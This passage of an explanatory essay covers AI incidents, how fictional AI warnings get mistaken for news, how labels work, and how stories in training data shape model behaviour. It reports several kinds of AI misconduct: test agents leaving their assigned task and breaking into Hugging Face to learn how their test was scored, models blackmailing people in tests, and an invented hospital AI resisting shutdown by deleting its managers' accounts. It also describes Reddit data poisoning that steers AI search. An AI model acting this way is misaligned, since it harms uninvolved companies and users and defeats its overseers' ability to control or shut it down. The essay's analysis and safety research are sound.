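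The project had no fixed set of questions to measure how often chatbots made the mistake, and newer models may do better. It does show that a plain disclaimer in the source is not enough to prevent it. The radio listeners of 1938 who tuned in late had missed the announcement, but a chatbot can have the whole paper, including the sentence that says it is invented, and still leave that sentence out of its answer.

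Some scientists also failed to notice that the disease was invented. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints in a paper for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper. They had probably not read the preprints. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists the episode in the same incident monitor as the blackmail tests.

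In June 2026 an AI search tool was fooled by a joke intended to fool AI models. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers, post absurd claims in the hope that AI companies will feed them to their models. One example in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* is the claim that American regulators now class a vanilla soy latte as three-bean soup. A favourite joke in the group is that Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies. The posts are satire to other members, who all know that they are false, but they are also a hoax aimed at AI models.

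A site called WKNA49 presented a joke as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist then told users that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and that Vance had also died of it. The answer cited the WKNA49 article and a real ABC News report about a man in Ohio. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and corrected the answer.

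OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* leaves open whether the false story came from the model's training data or from the pages it searched. The citation of WKNA49 suggests it came from the searched pages, a problem that is easier to fix but also easier to cause. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research which found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently get AI agents to pass on spam or scams.

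Writers of fictional warnings can end up in the same position as Black without meaning to fool anyone. A search tool asked about job cuts at ServiceNow could pick up the invented headline in Citrini Research's memo and leave out the preface.

### A real break-in that resembled the drone story

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

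This broadly resembles the story that Hamilton had to withdraw three years earlier, in which an AI system attacks something outside its assignment for the sake of a score. It also fits Scharre's expectation that such systems would look for loopholes in the scoring rather than turn on people. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have been looking for such a loophole, but doing so meant breaking into another company.

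People who already distrusted AI horror stories had a reason to dismiss this one as staged. Three months earlier, Quanta Magazine had called such stories "marketing copy" and suggested that companies publish frightening test results because fear is "the best advertising money can't buy." The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had left the instructions out of its account of the TaskRabbit test.

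The suspicion that a company exaggerated an incident to look powerful fits the break-in much less well. Hugging Face is a separate company, METR's investigators did not work for OpenAI, and in November California sued OpenAI over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A company is unlikely to invent an incident that involves another firm and ends in a lawsuit. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a story, but it doesn't prove the story false.

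The word "test" could also mislead people here. In 2025 it was crucial to accounts of the blackmail, because it meant that there was no victim. The agents at Hugging Face were also in a test, a cybersecurity evaluation, but they attacked a real company. Anyone who had learned from the earlier coverage that "in a test" means "not really" would have wrongly concluded that this attack had no victim either.

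In Quanta Magazine's essay, Mitchell, who thinks people read too much into chatbots, warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Her warning is a better guide to such cases than the essay's conclusion, because the damage doesn't depend on whether the system wants anything.

### Should journalists write that AI has "gone rogue"?

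Many reports of the break-in said the agents had "gone rogue". Anika Collier Navaroli's October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, advises journalists to avoid the phrase. Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's wifi after learning on a previous holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. She thinks describing AI in human terms makes it seem more capable than it is and distracts from the people who designed it and are responsible for its flaws.

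She cites the Associated Press, which warned journalists in September that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency recommends explaining what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

Most of this advice is sound. "Rogue" suggests a loyal servant who has turned traitor. It doesn't describe what the agents did, and it makes OpenAI look like a bystander. It also makes a true report sound like the drone story, because Vice used the word in its 2023 headline.

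But cautious wording can mislead as well. If a journalist wrote that an OpenAI security test had affected another company's systems, the sentence would avoid human terms, but no reader would guess that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack. Navaroli's comparison has the same weakness, because hotel guests are meant to use the wifi, whereas Hugging Face had not invited the agents in. Her own phrase, "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", places responsibility on the company but could suggest that its staff planned the attack.

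Banning every word that implies a goal would also make it harder to explain what happened. METR found that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored, which helps people predict what similar agents might do next. A writer can report this without claiming that the agents had feelings about their scores, just as people say a chess program is trying to trap a queen.

In experiments, neither describing AI in human terms nor using the phrase "killer robots" changed people's views much, so word choice may matter less than either side assumes. Leaving out a fact probably does more harm than choosing the wrong verb. This sentence follows the Associated Press's advice without making the event sound smaller than it was: "In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep isolated, joined an attack on Hugging Face."

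### Why a strange story may be true

When the Air Force denied the drone story, PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* concluded that "some things are too dystopian to be true." That was a fairly good rule in 2023. AI systems did little on their own, so a report of one attacking somebody was probably wrong.

Doubting AI stories that sound like films worked only because real incidents were dull, and real incidents have clearly become stranger. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that half of the AI incidents a person hears about are real, and that half of the invented ones sound like a film. If only 1 in 100 real incidents sounds like a film, the chance that a film-like story is real is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2 percent. If 40 in 100 do, the chance is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent, which is close to the 50 percent the person would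 have guessed without considering how the story sounds.

Invented stories often contain ordinary details that nobody would doubt, such as a Welsh town having a lot of roundabouts or people's eyes getting sore from staring at a screen. Someone who checks only the claims that sound strange will accept such stories and may reject a true report about Hugging Face.

A more useful test is whether anyone else could confirm the story. Hamilton's drone story had no named program, date or second witness, and Gizmodo remarked that these gaps had made it seem odd from the start. The break-in had a named victim and an outside investigator. Details alone are not enough. The DuckDuckGo answer had a date and two sources, but anyone who opened the ABC News link would have found a story about somebody else.

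## How to publish a fictional warning without misleading readers

Many people who mistook a fictional warning for news had seen only part of it, such as a headline, the middle of a broadcast or an AI-written summary. An author can't control which part people copy, but can make it clear in every part that the events are invented.

### Labels that survive copying

People who don't read the preface will miss a notice there saying that the scenario is fictional. To keep them from believing that the events happened, an author has to repeat the notice in the main text and put it inside the frame of every image and clip, so that it stays there when someone reposts one.

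The wording of the label also matters. In 2019 the communication researchers R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen published two experiments on false political posts, with 218 and 610 participants. They tested a flag from fact-checkers, one from other users, and one stating that the publisher called itself a humour site. The humour flag worked best, reducing belief in the posts and willingness to share them. Garrett suspects it worked because it explained why the claim was false. A scenario writer can do the same with a label such as "Invented events, written to show how an attack on a hospital might unfold". The word "scenario" alone is much less clear, because planners and forecasters also use it.

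Labels about how an image was made are less useful than warnings that it could mislead people. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Labels lowered belief in the claims by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (SD) in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. The label "AI-generated" alone lowered belief by 0.14 SD in the first experiment, while a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34 SD in the second. "AI-generated" is also the wrong label for a fictional warning because it doesn't indicate whether the events happened. A news site can illustrate a real event with an AI image, and *Slaughterbots* showed invented events with human actors.

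A video keeps much of its influence even when viewers are warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made deepfakes (AI-made videos of people saying things they never said) of two fictional characters, a local official who admits to taking a bribe and a vegan influencer who admits to eating a burger. Some participants first read that the video was a deepfake, and others read only that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

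| What people saw | Bribe video | Burger video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, specific (and false) warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | – |

About half the people given a specific warning still relied on the deepfake. In an earlier experiment with the bribe video, 54 percent of those who said they believed the warning relied on the video anyway. But the official was fictional, so some participants may have accepted the confession as true only within his story, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two further experiments in which a specific warning again worked only partly, and casting doubt on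 the speaker as well did not make it more effective.

General warnings made people less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, although those people were no more likely to call it a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. A website that publishes both fiction and research should therefore label each story as fiction, because a notice that "some content on this site is fictional" could weaken trust in the research.

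An author who labels some images should label all of them. If three pictures in a scenario are marked "invented" and the fourth isn't, readers have a reason to think the fourth is real. When only some items have a warning, people trust the others more, even after someone explains the labelling policy, according to a summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a similar result, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

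### Names, odds and sources

Invented names for firms and officials, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, also help keep readers from believing that the events happened. They protect real companies too, as van Geelen recognised after the memo spread, but an author has to check that no real firm already uses the name. No experiment has tested how many readers notice that a name is invented.

Stating a probability addresses a different error, the belief that the author is predicting the events. Words such as "unlikely" or "tail risk" are a poor substitute for a number. David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the UN climate panel's verbal terms as closer to fifty-fifty than the panel intended, and that printing numbers beside the words reduced the gap. The author should give the odds of a defined outcome by a certain date, and add that the exact storyline is far less likely. Journalists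 may quote the number as a forecast, but it will at least be the author's real opinion. Van Geelen gave his estimate of 10 to 15 percent on a podcast five days after the memo, and it would have been more useful in the memo itself.

Readers need a separate account of the evidence for background claims, listing which figures are real, where they come from and which ones the author made up. But many people will never open it, and readers of *The Kidnapping* picked up false facts from a story they could recognise as fiction. It is therefore safer to invent only the events and keep every statement about the existing world true.

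Including an action readers can take doesn't correct false beliefs, but the experiment with the fictional climate march suggests that it can keep frightened readers from concluding that nothing helps. The action has to suit the audience. A hospital manager can test whether the wards could run for a day without a piece of software, while a patient can only ask whether anyone has tested this.

Copies will still circulate without the label, and the author has to correct them quickly. The Royal Aeronautical Society took a week to correct its summary of the rogue drone talk, and by then news outlets around the world had reported the story. A correction should name the copied passage, explain why someone wrote it, and go first to the sites that repeated it. The author can send it sooner by drafting it before publishing the story. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones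 an alert about an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a second alert cancelling it, partly because it had no cancellation message ready.

### Rules for broadcasts and exercises

Broadcasters in the United States and Britain must follow rules on invented news. Before 1992, American regulators could hold a hoax against a station at licence renewal, or revoke its licence in extreme cases. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992) added fines, which are easier to use.

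Under the rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024), a station may not broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe if three conditions all hold:

- the station knows that the information is false
- it could foresee that the broadcast would cause substantial public harm
- the broadcast does directly cause such harm

FindLaw's *Broadcast hoaxes* (2025) defines the harm from a broadcast hoax as damage to property or to public health and safety, or the diversion of police and other emergency services from their work. The harm has to begin immediately. Regulators presume that a programme poses no foreseeable harm if a disclaimer clearly presents it as fiction and the station airs the disclaimer in a way that is reasonable in the circumstances.

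In Britain, *Section two* (2021) of the broadcasting regulator Ofcom's code requires stations to present simulated news so that there is "no reasonable possibility of the audience being misled" into taking it for real news. This rule has no conditions about harm. Another rule forbids factual programmes from materially misleading their audience. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), Ofcom has reminded broadcasters that its existing code also covers deepfakes.

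The two standards could lead to different rulings on the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast. An American station could point to its four announcements and argue about whether a gap of nearly 40 minutes was reasonable. A British regulator would need to ask only whether listeners who tuned in late could reasonably have taken the bulletins for news, and many did. Neither rule covers newsletters or think tank websites, so people who write AI scenarios can choose their own standard. The British one suits them better because it requires them to consider what the audience will believe, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

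Staff in emergency exercises typically mark every message, beginning and ending radio calls, emails and printed reports with words such as "exercise, exercise, exercise". They also agree on a different phrase, such as "no duff" in the British army, for a real emergency that happens during the exercise. Each message needs its own label because people receive the messages one at a time and may pass any of them on to somebody who has never heard of the exercise. Readers on social media receive pieces of a scenario in much the same way.

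Labeling can fail if the message contradicts the label. Hawaii's false alarm began with a drill in which a supervisor played a recorded warning. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." The employee who sent the alert later said he had heard that sentence and missed the rest. His colleagues in the room had understood that it was an exercise. Writers who want a scene to feel urgent should therefore avoid lines like "this is really happening", even if the scene is labeled as fiction.

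### One incident written twice

Here is an invented incident in the style of a news report, with a single notice at the top.

> *A fictional scenario*
>
> CALDERFORD, Tuesday. Hospitals in Calderford cancelled hundreds of operations today after the AI system that plans their shifts locked managers out. The system deleted 212 managers' accounts at 3:40 a.m., minutes after they tried to switch it off. Three hospitals turned ambulances away. A spokesperson advised patients not to come to any emergency department before Thursday. Ministers will meet tonight to discuss whether other cities should stop using the software.

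A screenshot of the middle paragraph looks like part of a real report about an AI that resisted being switched off. It leaves out the notice and the name of Calderford, the invented city that might have made someone suspicious. The paragraph gives an exact time but no year, so readers could think it describes the week in which it is posted. The advice about emergency departments is dangerous because a person with chest pains in any city might follow it.

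The same paragraph can be rewritten to work on its own:

> In this invented incident, set in 2031, the AI that plans shifts at the fictional Calderford hospitals deletes its managers' accounts when they try to switch it off. The fictional hospitals then have to turn ambulances away. We estimate about a 3 percent chance that an AI system will disrupt a real hospital in this way by the end of 2031.

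Both sentences of the story now include a label, so anyone who copies either one copies the label too. The present tense makes the passage read like a plot summary. The exact time, the count of accounts and the medical advice are gone; the first two only made the story look like a report. The last sentence is a forecast about the real world, and it still reads as one when quoted alone. (The 3 percent is made up for this example.) Below the story, the author could list what hospitals use such software for, with sources, and suggest that managers practise running a shift without it.

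The rewriting protects against careless copying but not against a forger, who can easily delete the word "fictional". It may not protect against AI summaries either, since chatbots described bixonimania as a real disease even though a paper about it stated that it was made up.

### What the labels cost

The second version is duller, because a reader who meets the word "fictional" in every sentence will find it hard to become absorbed. Appel and Maleckar found that labeling *Murder at the Mall* as fiction did not make it detectably less persuasive, but they put the label before the story, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of repeating it in every paragraph.

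Some measures, such as invented names, true background facts and a list of sources at the end, don't interrupt the story. A fiction label in the margin or across the top of each page interrupts it less than a reminder in the dialogue, and a screenshot will usually include it. An author can also reserve heavy labeling for the passages most likely to mislead when they stand alone, such as imitation headlines, official statements and charts.

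Labels may also reduce reach. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels lowered people's willingness to share a post by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.15 means that about 56 percent of people who saw a label were less willing to share than the average person who saw none. The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on sharing. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found that labels made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change whether people meant to share them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, the label on a policy message did not affect people's intention to share it, although 92 percent believed the label.

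All of these experiments tested posts that seemed factual. A story that people enjoy as fiction might lose fewer readers if it is labeled, and those it does lose may be the ones who would have shared it as news.

### When AI models learn from the story

A label that tells human readers a story is fiction may not stop AI models trained on the story from imitating the misbehaving AI it describes. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, its developers then teach it to act as a helpful assistant. If most AI characters in the collection deceive their makers, the model might do the same when it has to act as an AI. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*.

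Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small models from scratch on different text. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. One situation came from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The first results column covers situations like those in the added documents, and the second covers other situations.

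| Text used for pretraining | Similar situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50 percent, so the results of 45 and 51 percent are weak evidence that either model had learned to prefer misbehaviour. The effect of the good examples is much clearer, and it survived post-training. After that training, when the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the one with good examples 9 percent. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary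 text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. But when they added the documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

Multiple-choice answers from small models can't show what a powerful AI agent would do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used larger models and the blackmail test. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

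That is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that other stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In the same research, a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked even better. Anthropic nevertheless announced that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, objected that the company should take responsibility for its model instead of blaming everything people had written. That objection holds even if Anthropic is right about the cause, because the company chooses what to train on.

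Stories about humans can have the same effect. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after insults was 0.9 percent. In other experiments, the model copied characters who resembled it more often than characters who didn't. It picked up a harmless habit from helpful characters about 50 percent of the time, and from dismissive ones about 10 percent. If that holds for ordinary training, a polite assistant that secretly betrays its makers, as in many AI scenarios, may be a more harmful example for a model than a killer robot. But the researchers trained the model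 only on these stories at that stage, which gave each story far more weight than it would have among all the text on the internet.

One reason to filter such stories out of training data is Tice and colleagues' finding that removing most text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. Alek Westover of Redwood Research also made a security argument in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, saying that an AI that had never read about safety measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. This argument applies more to technical papers than to novels, but a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* contains both technical material and fiction.

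Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which a model can't learn from text that never mentions harmful AI. A filter for evil robots would also miss the human advisers in *Story Imprinting*. Transformer describes a compromise in which developers keep the stories but mark them as good or bad examples during training, in effect labelling them for the model. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), Ed Finn, who writes about science fiction and technology, also favours improving what models read.

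AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has been told to stop writing such stories. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it answers that post-training matters more than pretraining, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that cleaning the data is a better remedy than silence. The first point looks weaker since Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining still made a large difference after post-training. The second is stronger, because Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to pretraining, and a 40,000-token scenario would have to appear 125,000 times to match that. But a famous scenario is retold many times, and AI Futures Project concedes that a future AI might identify with the AI in its story if the plot proved eerily accurate.

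Turner told Transformer that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. On this evidence, an author has little reason to withhold a useful warning out of concern for its effect on AI models. An easy precaution is to include a canary, a unique string of characters that some researchers put in documents so that AI developers can find them and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for it and the copy they find still contains it.
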